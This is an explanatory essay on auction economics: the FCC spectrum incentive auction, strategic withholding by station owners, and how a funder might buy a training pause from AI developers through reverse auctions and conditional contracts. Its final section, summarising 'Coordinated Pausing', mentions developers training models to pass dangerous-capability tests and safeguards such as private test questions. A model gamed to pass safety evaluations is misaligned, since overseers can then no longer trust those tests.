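The gap between the stations' price and the wireless companies' bids closed mainly because the stations' price fell, although press coverage blamed the repeated cuts to the target on weak demand from wireless companies. Between the first and last stages, the target fell by a third, the wireless companies' bids by 15 percent and the stations' price by 88 percent. The last cut alone, from 108 to 84 MHz, reduced the stations' price by three-quarters. A few stations were worth far more than the rest, and a high target forced the FCC to buy more of them and to pay more to many cheaper stations. A buyer that insists on nearly complete coverage should expect the last part to cost much more than its share.

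A final phase of bidding added $136 million, according to Patrick Campbell of the law firm Paul, Weiss, and brought total revenue to nearly $19.8 billion. Wireless companies bought 70 of the 84 MHz, and the FCC reserved the other 14 for unlicensed use. The FCC's closing announcement, reprinted in Gotham Sound's *Now You FCC Them* (2017), reported 50 winning wireless bidders and began a 39-month period for moving stations. Next TV's *FCC's O'Rielly* put the budget for those moves at $1.75 billion. More than $7 billion was left for the Treasury.

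Ten large-city television markets received about three-quarters of the money paid to stations, and New York received 14 percent. Next TV's *FCC Auction's Biggest TV Station Payout* reports that the largest payment to a single station was $304 million. Of the 175 sellers, 30 accepted payment to move to a lower frequency band instead of giving up their place in the spectrum.

### Owners who could hold stations back

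The argument for honest bidding applies only to an owner with one station. Suppose that in the first example one company owns both A and B. If it bids honestly, it sells both for $500 million each, a profit of $600 million over what they are worth to it. If it instead withdraws B at the start, B takes the only channel. A and C can no longer fit, so the FCC freezes their prices at $900 million each. The company sells only A, but its profit rises to $800 million. The FCC still buys two stations but pays $1.8 billion instead of $1 billion.

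In general, withholding station B to sell station A at a higher price pays when

(900 − *s*) × φ*_A* > *s* × φ*_B* − *v_B*

where *s* is the base price at which the auction would otherwise have frozen A and B, φ*_A* and φ*_B* are their weights, and *v_B* is what B is worth to its owner. The left side is the extra money for A, and the right side is the lost profit on B. The best station to withhold is therefore one with a low weight that is worth keeping, and the best one to sell has a high weight.

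Investors had time to prepare because the FCC proposed the auction in 2010. Between 2011 and 2015, three private equity firms, LocusPoint, NRJ and OTA, bought 48 stations for at least $380 million. Many of the stations were failing or in financial distress. The FCC welcomed outside investors because it expected them to sell more readily than owners sentimentally attached to broadcasting. Milgrom and Segal acknowledge that market power became a larger concern after they had largely finished the design, as investors bought several stations in the same market.

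Doraszelski and colleagues estimated how much withholding could have raised payouts to station owners. They estimated each station's value from data on advertising revenue, cash flow and past sales. They then simulated the auction with 100 random draws of these values, once with every station bidding honestly and once with owners free to withhold some of their stations in the same local market. For each draw they looked for every equilibrium, meaning every combination of bids in which no owner could gain by changing only its own bids.

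With the initial target of 126 MHz, withholding raised total payments by 42.4 percent, from $15.8 billion to $22.5 billion. With the final target of 84 MHz, it raised them by 13.5 percent, from $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion. Owners with only one station in a market gained almost as much in percentage terms, though they withheld nothing. Very little withholding was needed to produce these increases. At the final target, owners had to withdraw about 29 of the 498 stations that shared an owner with another station in the same market.

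In a simulated auction in Philadelphia, NRJ profited by withholding a nearly worthless station. It owned two stations there, with estimated values of $15.3 million and $0.2 million. By withholding the second, it gave up a profit of $40.6 million but gained $51.8 million on the first. The FCC's total payments in the city rose from $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion.

The percentages are uncertain, because the simulations predicted total payments of only $2.8 billion at the final target, compared with the $10.1 billion the FCC paid. Limiting the simulations to the stations that really took part raises the prediction to $4.8 billion and lowers the effect of withholding to 9.8 percent. Doraszelski and colleagues think they have probably understated the effect, since they did not let owners coordinate bids across neighbouring markets. When they allowed NRJ to do so with one extra station, payments in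 Philadelphia rose by another 6.3 percent. The estimated values of individual stations could also be far off. The estimate for KCBS in Los Angeles was $3.3 billion, but its owner stayed in the real auction until the offer had fallen to $205 million.

It is also hard to prove that anyone withheld stations. The three investment firms sold 19 of their 48 stations in the auction and sold another 26 at a loss soon afterwards. Doraszelski and colleagues consider this consistent with withholding, because a firm that only wanted to resell stations to the FCC would have tried to sell them all. But in their simulations the firms sold an average of 18.7 stations when everyone bid honestly and 18.5 when owners could withhold, so the number sold is almost no evidence either way. The simulations do show that withholding could be profitable under the auction's rules, and the firms had bought stations unusually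 well suited to it. NRJ made $527 million on the seven stations it sold to the FCC, and OTA made $402 million on ten.

Withholding mostly moved money from the government to station owners and did little to change which stations went off the air. Doraszelski and colleagues propose a simple rule that could have prevented most of this transfer. An owner who withdraws a station would also have to withdraw all its stations with higher weights, so it could no longer give up selling a small station to get a higher price for a large one. In the simulations, this rule reduced the extra cost to 4.6 percent at the initial target and 3.9 percent at the final one.

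The buyer's limit on lost audience also affected the sellers' power. When Doraszelski and colleagues relaxed it from 0.5 percent to 2 or 10 percent in their analysis of Philadelphia, more stations could substitute for one another, so payments and the gains from withholding both fell.

### Where AI developers differ

The FCC had more than a thousand sellers and could do without most of them. The six-month halt priced earlier involved five developers. With five sellers there are only 32 possible sets of accepted bids, so the check that required special software for television would be trivial. Competition would be much harder to obtain. If the funder needs all five, none can leave without defeating the purpose, and the FCC's rules would freeze every price at the opening offer, which the funder would have to choose without help from the bidding. A developer with several large clusters could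 also use the station owners' tactic of holding one back, so the funder would need a rule about which clusters an owner may withdraw.

The FCC could also resell what it bought. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that broadcasting was a relatively low-value use of the spectrum, and wireless companies would pay more for it than many stations needed to give it up. A funder could not resell a pause, because everyone it made safer would benefit whether or not they paid. A funder that bought chips could resell them, but if the new owners used them for training, the purchase would achieve nothing. Taxpayers or donors would therefore have to bear the whole cost. They would also have no resale revenue to limit their spending, whereas the FCC could not accept a bill of $86.4 billion when wireless companies had offered $23.1 billion.

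It was also easier for the FCC to make sure it got what it paid for, because a station needs a licence to broadcast and the FCC could cancel it. Any receiver in range could detect a station that kept transmitting on its old frequency. WNBC in New York sold its spectrum and stayed on the air by sharing another station's channel, but the FCC still got the frequencies it had bought. If a developer took money to pause and then trained its next model on someone else's chips, the funder would not get the pause it had paid for, and would find out only if it was monitoring those chips too.

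## A worked reverse auction for training compute

A reverse auction needs one rule for choosing sellers and another for paying them. The example below uses numbers to show how both work when developers receive the money. The University of Maryland's *UMD Research Sends AI Safety to Market* describes an earlier proposal by researchers in which developers bid for a regulator's approval of their models, and every bidder pays whether or not it wins.

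Five fictional developers own 100 units of training compute between them, and a funder wants some of them to stop training for six months. All the figures are invented.

| Developer | Units of compute | Pause cost ($ billion) | Cost per unit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 1.50 |
| B | 25 | 30 | 1.20 |
| C | 15 | 12 | 0.80 |
| D | 12 | 9 | 0.75 |
| E | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |

The funder knows how many units each developer has, but only the developer knows what pausing would cost it. Each developer sells all of its capacity or none. As in the earlier auction, a developer's cost does not depend on whether its rivals pause.

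### The cheapest way to stop 60 units

Suppose at least 60 units must stop. The cheapest set is B, C, D and E, which have exactly 60 units between them. Pausing would cost them $55 billion in total. If A is included, the funder needs another 20 units from the others. The cheapest set that includes A is A, D and E, at $73 billion. A, C and E would cost $76 billion, A, C and D $81 billion, and A and B $90 billion.

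The funder can find this set only if developers bid honestly. The Vickrey auction described earlier, which economists also call the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, gives them a reason to. The funder pays each winner the most it could have asked and still won:

payment = lowest total bid of any adequate set without this seller − sum of the other winners' bids

Without B, the best set is A, D and E, which costs $73 billion. The other winners, C, D and E, bid a total of $25 billion. The funder therefore pays B the difference, $48 billion.

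| Winner | Best set without it | Cost of that set ($ billion) | Other winners' bids ($ billion) | Payment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A, D, E | 73 | 25 | 48 |
| C | A, D, E | 73 | 43 | 30 |
| D | A, C, E | 76 | 46 | 30 |
| E | A, C, D | 81 | 51 | 30 |

The payments add up to $138 billion, two and a half times the true cost. E receives $30 billion for a pause that costs it $4 billion. If the funder knew everyone's costs, it could pay all five developers to pause for $115 billion.

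As in the three-developer auction, B cannot gain by misstating its cost. If it bids below $48 billion, it wins and receives $48 billion, and if it bids higher, the funder switches to A, D and E.

To prove this in general, let *M* be the lowest total bid of any adequate set without the seller, *K* the sum of the other winners' bids and *c* the seller's true cost. A winning seller makes a profit of *M* − *K* − *c*. Its bid cannot change *M*, so it wants the funder to choose the set with the lowest *K* + *c*. The funder chooses that set when the seller bids *c*.

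Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, show that the argument still works when the buyer adds conditions on the whole set of winners, such as requiring that together they have twice the capacity it ordered. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, VCG is the only design that makes honest bidding best, always picks the cheapest set and pays losers nothing. A funder who wants honest bids at a lower price will therefore sometimes have to buy a more expensive set than necessary.

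The falling-price format from the spectrum auction makes that trade. Suppose the funder offers every developer the same price per unit and gradually lowers it. Developer A leaves when the offer falls below $1.50 billion per unit. The remaining four have exactly 60 units, so the funder needs all of them and freezes the price there. It buys the same four pauses for $90 billion instead of $138 billion.

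The funder saves $48 billion because it would have given up on B sooner. If pausing cost B $40 billion, or $1.60 billion per unit, B would have left before A. The funder would then have bought A, D and E, at a pause cost of $73 billion, although the set with B would have cost only $65 billion. Computer scientists call auctions that avoid large overpayments frugal, and *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (2009) explains that VCG's high payments motivated the search for them.

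### The largest developer keeps training

In both formats A loses the auction and continues to train with 40 units. Total compute in use falls by 60 percent, but the largest possible training run is as big as before. The reduction is useful if the danger comes from the overall pace of research. If the danger comes from the single most capable model, the funder has spent at least $90 billion removing A's competitors.

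Proposals for a pause often limit individual training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a system that would prevent runs above agreed thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable*, compare eight schemes for stopping or verifying AI training and list the FLOP thresholds their designers suggested.

A limit on the size of a single run leaves much less room for competition. Suppose the funder wants no one to be able to use more than 20 units on one run. A and B must both stop, at a true cost of $90 billion. Nobody else's pause can replace either of theirs, so the funder is negotiating separately with two monopolists. It also has no contract with C and D, which could combine their 27 units for a run above the limit.

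Letting developers sell part of their capacity would make a target for total compute cheaper to meet. If A would sell any number of its units for $1.50 billion each, the funder could replace E's 8 units with 8 of A's for $12 billion. E could then get at most $12 billion for its pause, instead of $30 billion. The total VCG bill would fall from $138 billion to $90 billion, the same as in the falling-price auction.

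But if A did sell 8 units, it would keep 32, which might still be enough to train a frontier model. The funder should accept a partial bid only if what the seller keeps is too small for a frontier run. If sellers could keep at most 20 units, A would have to sell at least 20 of its 40. It would probably ask for far more than half of $60 billion, because most of the cost of a pause comes from not having the next model. A funder who gets a low-priced partial bid should suspect that the developer is selling capacity it does not need for training.

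### Five more units make A indispensable

If the funder raises the target from 60 units to 65, B, C, D and E together can no longer meet it. A becomes a pivotal seller, meaning that no set of bids without A can meet the target. The cheapest set that does is now A, C and D, with 67 units and a true cost of $81 billion.

C and D still face competition, because the funder could replace either of them by buying A and B for $90 billion. Under VCG, C therefore receives $21 billion and D receives $18 billion. Every adequate set includes A, so the formula gives no figure for A's payment, and A can ask for as much as the funder is willing to pay.

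The usual protection is a reserve price. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues, 2011) tests a version of VCG in which the buyer rejects any set whose bids exceed a fixed total. With a limit of $150 billion, A could bid up to $129 billion and still win, because C and D together bid $21 billion. A is therefore paid $129 billion, and the funder spends $168 billion in all. Spending can exceed the limit because this kind of reserve restricts only the bids the funder accepts.

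The premium above true cost grows well before any seller becomes pivotal.

| Units that must stop | Cheapest set | True cost ($ billion) | VCG payments ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | B, C | 42 | 61 |
| 50 | B, C, D | 51 | 108 |
| 60 | B, C, D, E | 55 | 138 |
| 65 | A, C, D | 81 | No limit without a reserve |

Raising the target from 50 units to 60 adds $4 billion to the true cost and $30 billion to the payments. A higher target leaves the funder fewer ways to meet it, so each seller becomes harder to replace. A funder should therefore find out what several targets would cost before committing to one. If it announces in advance that it won't accept less than 65 units, A will know it can demand any price.

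### The best offer to a single seller

A funder facing a pivotal seller needs a reserve price based on something other than the seller's demands. Suppose a pause is worth *V* to the funder. The funder doesn't know the seller's cost *c* but has some idea of which costs are likely. Let *F*(*p*) be the probability that *c* is at most *p*, and let *f*(*p*) be the density at *p*, which measures how likely costs very close to *p* are.

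If the funder makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer of *p*, the seller accepts whenever its cost is at most *p*. The funder's expected gain is

(*V* − *p*) × *F*(*p*)

Raising the offer slightly has two effects. It wins over sellers whose costs are just above *p*, which brings the funder *V* − *p* with a probability proportional to *f*(*p*). It also pays more to a seller who would have accepted anyway, which happens with probability *F*(*p*). At the best offer the two effects balance:

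(*V* − *p*) × *f*(*p*) = *F*(*p*)

Rearranging gives

*V* = *p* + *F*(*p*)/*f*(*p*)

The funder should therefore buy only if *c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*) is at most *V*. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) derives the original result for a seller who doesn't know buyers' valuations. *From Welfare to Utility* (Eden, Goldner and colleagues, 2026) uses the version for a buyer and calls *c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*) the seller's virtual cost. The simple rule applies only if virtual cost never falls as true cost rises.

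Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the pause is worth 80. Then *F*(*p*) is *p*/100 and *f*(*p*) is 1/100, so *F*(*p*)/*f*(*p*) is *p*. The formula becomes 80 = 2*p*, and the best offer is 40. The seller accepts 40 percent of the time, and the funder's expected gain is 16.

An offer of 80 would be accepted twice as often, but the funder would gain nothing, because it would pay exactly what the pause is worth. However, a developer whose cost is between 40 and 80 would reject an offer of 40, even though the pause is worth more than it costs. A government that cared as much about the developer's profit as about its own budget would offer 80.

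*The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions* (Bulow and Roberts, 1989) shows that Myerson's problem is almost the same as that of a monopolist who charges different groups different prices. In a reverse auction, the buyer is like an employer who must raise everyone's wage to attract one more worker. Hiring that worker costs the employer the new worker's wage plus the raises for all the others, and virtual cost includes a similar extra amount.

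The formula is only as good as the funder's estimate of likely costs. Eden and colleagues prove that without such an estimate, no honest pricing rule guarantees the buyer any fixed share of the best possible gain, even with one seller. The earlier estimate for the five real developers ran from $3 billion to $169 billion. If they negotiated as one seller, every cost in that range were equally likely and the halt were worth $200 billion, the best offer would be about $102 billion. The developers would refuse it about 41 percent of the time, even though the halt would be worth more than the highest cost in the range.

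A buyer facing several interchangeable sellers minimises its expected payments by choosing those with the lowest virtual costs. *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (2012) proves this for sellers whose costs come from the same distribution. The same idea can lower the bill for stopping 60 units. If each fictional developer's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to some high ceiling, each virtual cost is twice the true cost, so B, C, D and E remain the best set. But the funder should buy only if twice the set's total cost is below the value of the pause.

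If the pause is worth $140 billion, the funder should therefore reject any set whose bids total more than $70 billion. With that reserve, it pays B $45 billion, C $27 billion, D $24 billion and E $19 billion, or $115 billion in total. Without the reserve, it would have paid $138 billion and gained only $2 billion. But if the cheapest set had cost $80 billion, the funder would have bought nothing with the reserve in place.

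### A funder who cannot walk away

A 60 percent chance of refusal is reasonable for an ordinary purchase such as office furniture, but a funder who believes that six more months of training could end in catastrophe would value the pause (*V*) at much more than 80. If *V* is 200, the formula gives an offer of 100, which is the highest possible cost, so every seller accepts. A seller whose true cost is 10 then makes a profit of 90.

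Paying that much is sensible if 100 is the highest possible cost. But a funder learns about costs partly from the sellers, who have an incentive to exaggerate them. A seller who knows that the pause is worth 200 may also refuse 100 and wait for a better offer.

The funder's ability to walk away matters even when the stakes are moderate. In the earlier case, the pause is worth 80 and the funder offers 40. If the seller refuses, the funder concludes that the seller's cost is between 40 and 100, and the formula now gives a second offer of 60. A seller with a cost of 30 would gain 10 by accepting the first offer and 30 by waiting for the second, so it will refuse the first if it thinks the chance of a second is more than one in three. The offer of 40 therefore works as calculated only if the seller believes it is final.

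A legislature could try to make the reserve final by setting aside a fixed sum or by giving the decision to an independent agency. But sellers might reasonably expect the legislature to vote for more money if the auction failed and the danger was as great as it had claimed. Making a stronger case that the pause is necessary therefore makes a government's threat to go without it less credible.

An alternative that the funder would actually use is more persuasive. Iwasaki and colleagues note that a reserve makes most sense when the buyer already has another way to do the job at the reserve price. A funder with an equally good alternative costing $70 billion loses nothing by rejecting a bid of $71 billion. The alternative could be a smaller purchase from other developers or a legal power of compulsory purchase. Without an alternative, a frightened buyer and a pivotal seller will probably settle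 on a price that has little to do with the seller's costs.

### Agreements among bidders

With only five sellers, collusion would be easy to organise. *Bidder collusion* (2006) calls it probably the most serious practical threat to auction revenue and points out that the many American court cases involve only the bidders who were caught.

Under VCG, sellers can collude by asking too little as well as too much, though buyers usually look for collusion among high bids. Suppose B, C, D and E agree to bid zero in the auction for 60 units, while A honestly bids $60 billion. The best set without B now costs $60 billion, because it includes A at $60 billion and D and E at zero. The funder pays B that cost minus the other winners' bids, which total zero, so B receives $60 billion. C, D and E each receive $60 billion by the same calculation, and the total bill rises from $138 billion to $240 billion.

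No member of the group can gain by breaking this agreement, because its bid does not affect its own payment. The $70 billion reserve does not prevent the scheme, since the bids total zero. The funder would have to limit the payments rather than the bids. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a similar trick in an ordinary auction, where two bidders who would have lost agree to bid far more than the goods are worth to them and win them for nothing.

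A could do even more damage by not bidding. It loses the auction for 60 units and receives nothing, so it has nothing to lose. But its bid limits the other four developers' payments. Without A, all four become pivotal, and if the funder's reserve is $150 billion, their VCG payments rise to $435 billion. The winners could pay A many billions not to bid and still make far more than under honest bidding.

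Graham and Marshall (1987) analysed this kind of agreement for ordinary auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. A group of colluding bidders, called a ring, gains from withdrawing all but one of its members only if it includes the two strongest bidders. The same is true of the earlier reverse auction, where three developers had pause costs of $200 million, $300 million and $500 million. If the two with the lowest costs collude and one withdraws, the other receives $500 million instead of $300 million. If the first and third collude, they gain nothing, because the second developer's bid still sets the price at $300 million.

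Klemperer (2002) considers auctions with open bidding particularly vulnerable to collusion. He suggests ending them with a round of sealed bids and calls for stronger antitrust policy in auction markets. A funder could lower its offers openly at first, then ask the remaining developers for final sealed prices. This would make it harder for developers to watch each other and punish anyone who broke an agreement to collude. But if the funder paid the winners their own final bids, honest bidding would no longer be the best strategy.

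The funder would also have to manage safety talks between developers, who could easily use them to discuss what to charge for slowing down. Separate negotiating teams, a ban on sharing bids and large rewards for informants would help, but they couldn't stop a developer from guessing that it would profit if a rival stayed out of the auction.

### Splitting and merging before the auction

A developer can also change the result by changing who owns the compute. Suppose B splits into two companies, one with 13 units and the other with 12, each with a pause cost of $15 billion. The funder needs both to reach 60 units, so each gets the full premium B would have received. The funder pays each company $33 billion, or $66 billion in total, instead of the $48 billion it would have paid B.

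Iwasaki and colleagues designed an auction that removes this incentive by adding a penalty that grows with the number of sellers in a set. The buyer fixes a reserve *r* and adds half of *r* to the total bid of a two-seller set, three-quarters to that of a three-seller set and seven-eighths to that of a four-seller set. It then chooses the set with the lowest adjusted total, if that total is no more than *r*. Each winner receives the highest amount it could have bid and still won. Sellers gain nothing by splitting, and the total payment never exceeds *r*.

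For the five developers, with a reserve of $200 billion, this design gives the cheapest four-seller set an adjusted total of $230 billion. A and B together come to $190 billion, so the funder buys their pauses, paying A $70 billion and B $40 billion. This stops 65 units for $110 billion and pauses A, the largest developer. Plain VCG costs $138 billion and leaves A running.

The result is partly luck, because A and B are the only pair with 60 units. With a reserve below $180 billion, the funder would have bought nothing. The true cost of the purchase has also risen from $55 billion to $90 billion. Iwasaki and colleagues simulated a buyer purchasing routes through random networks, and the penalty design achieved about 80 percent of VCG's economic gain on average.

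VCG usually discourages winners from merging. If D and E merged, they would have 20 units and receive $48 billion, compared with $60 billion as separate companies. Ausubel and Milgrom criticise this effect because it can prevent mergers that would make the companies more efficient.

A merger with A has the opposite effect. If A bought E, it would control 48 units and the other three developers would have only 52, so the buyer could not reach its target of 60 without the merged company. With a reserve of $150 billion, the merged company would receive $141 billion for a pause that costs it $64 billion. Its profit of $77 billion is much larger than the $26 billion that E would have made alone, so A could pay a high price for E and still gain.

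A funder can block both tactics by fixing the list of owners on a date before it announces the auction and treating companies under common control as one seller. Frontier developers are too well known to hide a merger, but it would be easier for them to change which company holds a data centre. A developer might move a cluster to a subsidiary or lease it to a friendly cloud company, which would then bid separately.

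### When the money is limited

A philanthropic funder might have $100 billion and be unable to raise more. The cheapest set for stopping 60 units has a true cost of $55 billion, but VCG would pay $138 billion. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) studies auctions that elicit honest bids and whose payments never exceed a fixed budget. It gives an example in which VCG pays each winner an amount equal to the entire budget.

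With a strict target, the problem has no general solution. Suppose A's cost is above $100 billion, so that B, C, D and E form the only set the funder can afford. The funder promises to buy their pauses whenever their true costs total $100 billion or less. B could have asked for $75 billion and still been chosen, because the other three bid $25 billion. To give B no reason to overstate its cost, the funder must pay it at least $75 billion. By the same reasoning, it must pay C $57 billion, D $54 billion and E $49 billion. These payments total $235 billion, more than twice the budget.

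Singer proves that the difficulty is general. When a buyer must hire a complete team of more than one seller, no honest auction can guarantee both that it stays within the budget and that it buys the team whenever the budget covers the team's true costs. One indispensable seller can take the whole budget. Singer gives the example of someone who must buy a corkscrew along with several bottles of wine, which are worthless without it.

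Singer's alternative works when each additional seller is useful without the others. The funder ranks developers by cost per unit, lowest first, and accepts each one as long as its cost per unit is no more than the budget divided by the total units accepted, including its own. With $100 billion, the funder accepts E, D, C and B. B costs $1.20 billion per unit, which is below the limit of $1.67 billion ($100 billion divided by 60 units). A costs $1.50 billion per unit, which is above the limit of $1 billion, so the funder stops there.

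The funder pays the four winners $1.50 billion per unit, because any of them that asked for more would have ranked behind A. The total is $90 billion, which leaves $10 billion unspent. The funder can afford all four pauses because it was prepared to accept fewer. If B had asked for more than $37.5 billion, the funder would have bought only 35 units, without B's.

With a budget of $50 billion, the funder would still stop 35 units. B would be too expensive, and it would pay C, D and E a total of $42 billion. If the funder had known everyone's costs, it could have stopped 48 units by paying B, C and E their true costs, a total of $46 billion. When all sellers offer the same thing, Singer's rule always buys at least half as much as a fully informed buyer could.

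But if a pause is worthless unless 60 units stop, spending $42 billion to stop fewer achieves nothing. The funder would do better to keep its money unless it can buy a complete team, meaning a set of developers who together stop at least 60 units.

A government may be able to exceed its budget in a bad year if it spends less in others. Eden and colleagues call this a soft budget, which the buyer must meet only on average. They find the best possible auction for a soft budget when the buyer knows the likely costs and each seller adds a fixed value. With a hard budget, simple posted prices guarantee at least a fifth of the best achievable gain. These results do not cover a pause that works only if several developers join, because one developer's participation then adds no value without the others'.

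### Buying the same pause again

A funder who wants to renew the pause after six months would already know what each developer bid. If B bids its true cost of $30 billion in the first auction, it receives $48 billion, a profit of $18 billion. But the funder may offer B just over $30 billion for the second pause, which would leave B with almost no profit.

B can avoid this by bidding $47 billion in the first auction. If the other developers bid honestly, B still wins and receives $48 billion. The funder then believes that B's cost is $47 billion and offers about that much for the second pause. B gains about $17 billion from the second pause without losing anything in the first auction. Honest bidding is the best strategy under VCG only if the buyer does not use the bids to set later offers to the sellers.

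If all four developers exaggerate their costs, their combined bid may be too high to win. Suppose B, C, D and E each add $10 billion to their bids. Together they now ask for $95 billion, while A, D and E ask for $93 billion. The funder buys A's pause instead of B's and C's, although the true cost of the set with A is $18 billion higher.

The funder could promise to ignore old bids, and an independent auctioneer could destroy them after calculating the payments. In a falling-price auction, the funder would learn only that each winner would accept $1.50 billion per unit. The funder could also buy a longer pause at the start and release the developers early if the pause became unnecessary, but it would have to commit more money before knowing whether the pause was useful.

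Old bids would become less useful to the funder over time anyway. A developer whose fleet and revenue have doubled since the last auction has a different pause cost and would probably refuse last year's price. Collusion is a more lasting problem. Developers who expect to meet in repeated auctions can punish anyone who breaks an agreement, and each published list of winners and payments helps them detect cheating.

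## Payments that depend on whether rivals also stop

A developer wants more money to stop alone than to stop with its rivals, although the auctions above treated its pause cost as fixed. Anthropic already makes its restraint depend on rivals. In February 2026 it said it would no longer commit to delaying potentially dangerous research on its own if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to a newsletter from the law firm Cravath (2026). A funder can pay less by offering each developer a contract that takes effect only if its rivals also sign.

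### Two developers, two kinds of offer

Suppose A and B are the only developers. The table compares each outcome with the one in which both keep training. The figures, in billions of dollars, are invented.

| | B trains | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A trains | A 0, B 0 | A +20, B −50 |
| A pauses | A −50, B +20 | A −15, B −15 |

Unlike in the race described at the start, a joint pause here costs each developer $15 billion, and neither will agree to it unpaid.

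Suppose a funder offers each developer a payment for pausing, whatever the other one does. If A expects B to train, pausing costs A $50 billion. If A expects B to pause, then by pausing too it gives up a $20 billion gain and takes a $15 billion loss, so it wants $35 billion. For A to accept in either case, the offer must be $50 billion. The same is true for B, so the funder pays $100 billion in total.

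The funder could offer each developer $35 billion. Each would accept if it were sure the other would too, but if A suspects that B will refuse, A refuses as well. It would be safer to pay A $50 billion and show B the signed contract. Knowing that A will pause, B accepts $35 billion, for a total of $85 billion. The economist Ilya Segal analysed such unequal offers in 2003 under the name "divide and conquer".

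Now suppose the contracts take effect only if both developers sign. If A refuses, B does not have to pause, so both train and A's result is zero. A can no longer gain $20 billion by letting B pause alone, and no longer risks losing $50 billion by pausing alone. It only has to consider the $15 billion cost of a joint pause. The funder can therefore offer each developer $15 billion, or $30 billion in total.

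Let *a* be a developer's loss from pausing alone, *j* its loss from a joint pause and *g* its gain from training while the other developer pauses. A separate offer must cover the larger of *a* and *j* + *g*, while a conditional offer only has to cover *j*. The saving is largest when developers most fear falling behind each other.

### What happens to a developer that refuses

The conditional offer is cheaper because it changes what happens if a developer refuses. Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti worked out this idea in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (1996), which studies a seller whose sale to one buyer harms the others. Suppose two countries each value a weapon at 10 and would each lose 30 if the other got it. Each would pay up to 40 for the weapon, including 30 to keep it from its rival. But the seller can make 60 without selling it, by charging each country 30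 and threatening to arm the rival of any country that refuses. The three economists found that a seller does best to keep the object when the harm to others is much larger than its value to the buyer.

A funder also has to decide what to do if a developer refuses to pause. A would gain $20 billion by refusing if the funder kept paying B to pause, but nothing if the funder cancelled B's contract. To push the price below $15 billion, the funder would have to make refusal worse than an ordinary race, perhaps by threatening to buy chips for B, but a funder that wants less training can hardly make that threat.

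Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) covers the general case of one party making deals with several others who are affected by each other's deals. When the offers are public and fixed, he finds that the inefficiency comes from the deals' effect on those who refuse. In the example, this effect is the $20 billion, which adds to the price of a pause and may lead a funder to give up on a purchase that would have been worth its true cost. The inefficiency disappears if each deal can depend on everybody's answers. Segal analyses secret offers separately, because a developer that can't see its rival's contract must guess whether the rival has to stop. A funder using conditional offers should therefore publish them.

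Both developers might still refuse. If A expects B to refuse, A gets the same result whether or not it signs, so it has no particular reason to sign. In 1998, Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy he called a dominant assurance contract, meant for people deciding whether to contribute to something they would all share. The organiser collects the pledges only if enough people sign. If too few do, it pays a small bonus to those who signed.

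With two developers, A and B, the funder could offer $16 billion each if both sign, and a $1 billion bonus to a developer that signs when its rival refuses. If B signs, A makes a profit of $1 billion by signing. If B refuses, A collects the bonus by signing and keeps training. Signing is better in both cases, so both sign, and the funder pays $32 billion and no bonus. The bonus should be small, because otherwise the developers could agree that only one will sign and then split it.

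### Holding out for more

A bonus reduces each developer's fear that the other will refuse, but it does little to stop either from holding out for more money. Suppose everyone knows that a joint pause is worth $100 billion to the funder, and B has signed for $16 billion. A knows that the contract fails without it and that the funder would still gain by paying it anything up to $84 billion, so it may well ask for $80 billion. The condition that made the pause cheap also lets each developer block the deal, so B could make the same demand if A signed first.

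If the funder promised to pay both developers the same amount, its refusal to raise the offer would be more believable. Any increase for A would then cost the funder twice as much, and it would lose money if it offered more than $50 billion each. That limit is still far above $15 billion.

The problem grows with the number of signatures required. If five developers must all sign and each has a 90 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the contract has only a 59 percent chance of taking effect. If any four are enough, the chance rises to 92 percent. But relaxing the condition to avoid holdouts also restores some of the temptation not to sign, because a developer that expects the other four to sign can stay out and gain from their pause.

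### A developer outside the contract

Suppose there is a third developer, C. If all three pause, each loses $15 billion. If only A and B pause, C gets ahead of them, so A and B lose $30 billion each and C gains $20 billion.

A contract that covers only A and B costs $60 billion, and C keeps training. A contract that takes effect only if all three sign costs $45 billion and stops everyone.

Signing A and B now and C later is worse still. By then C has its $20 billion gain, so it wants $35 billion to join, which brings the total to $95 billion. The funder can reduce this to $65 billion if the original contracts lower A's and B's payments to $15 billion each once C signs, but that is still $20 billion more than it would have paid by approaching all three together.

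### Pauses triggered by a failed test

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a scheme in which a developer's pause depends on danger as well as on rivals. If a frontier model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones. The other developers receive a warning and do the same with their own similar models, and nobody publishes related research. Developers resume once they have met safety thresholds, which may be stricter than the level that triggered the pause.

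In the version that Alaga and Schuett find especially promising, every developer lets a single auditor test its frontier models, warn the other developers about a failure and decide when work can resume. Alaga and Schuett expect developers to accept this only if they trust the auditor, the tests are fairly objective and their main competitors take part. Even then, developers might refuse, because a pause could cost each of them billions of dollars in revenue. The scheme includes contractual penalties in one version and fines in another, but it doesn't pay developers that stop. In the two-developer example, it would protect each company from the $50 billion loss of stopping alone, but not from the $15 billion loss.

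A funder could cover that loss fairly cheaply because the pause might never happen. If a model has a one-in-five chance of failing in a given year, each developer's expected loss is $3 billion. The funder could pay each developer that amount as an annual retainer instead of paying $15 billion for a pause that is certain to happen.

Paying only when a model fails would be riskier. A developer that receives $20 billion for a pause that costs it $15 billion would like one of its models to fail. With a retainer, it keeps the money either way and bears the full loss if a model fails, so it has a strong incentive to train its models to pass the tests. *Coordinated Pausing* expects developers to game tests this way even without payments and suggests keeping some test questions private. It also warns that a developer might dishonestly trigger a pause, either to delay competitors if it is leading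 or to catch up if it has fallen behind. It proposes safeguards including transparent testing and protections for whistleblowers.

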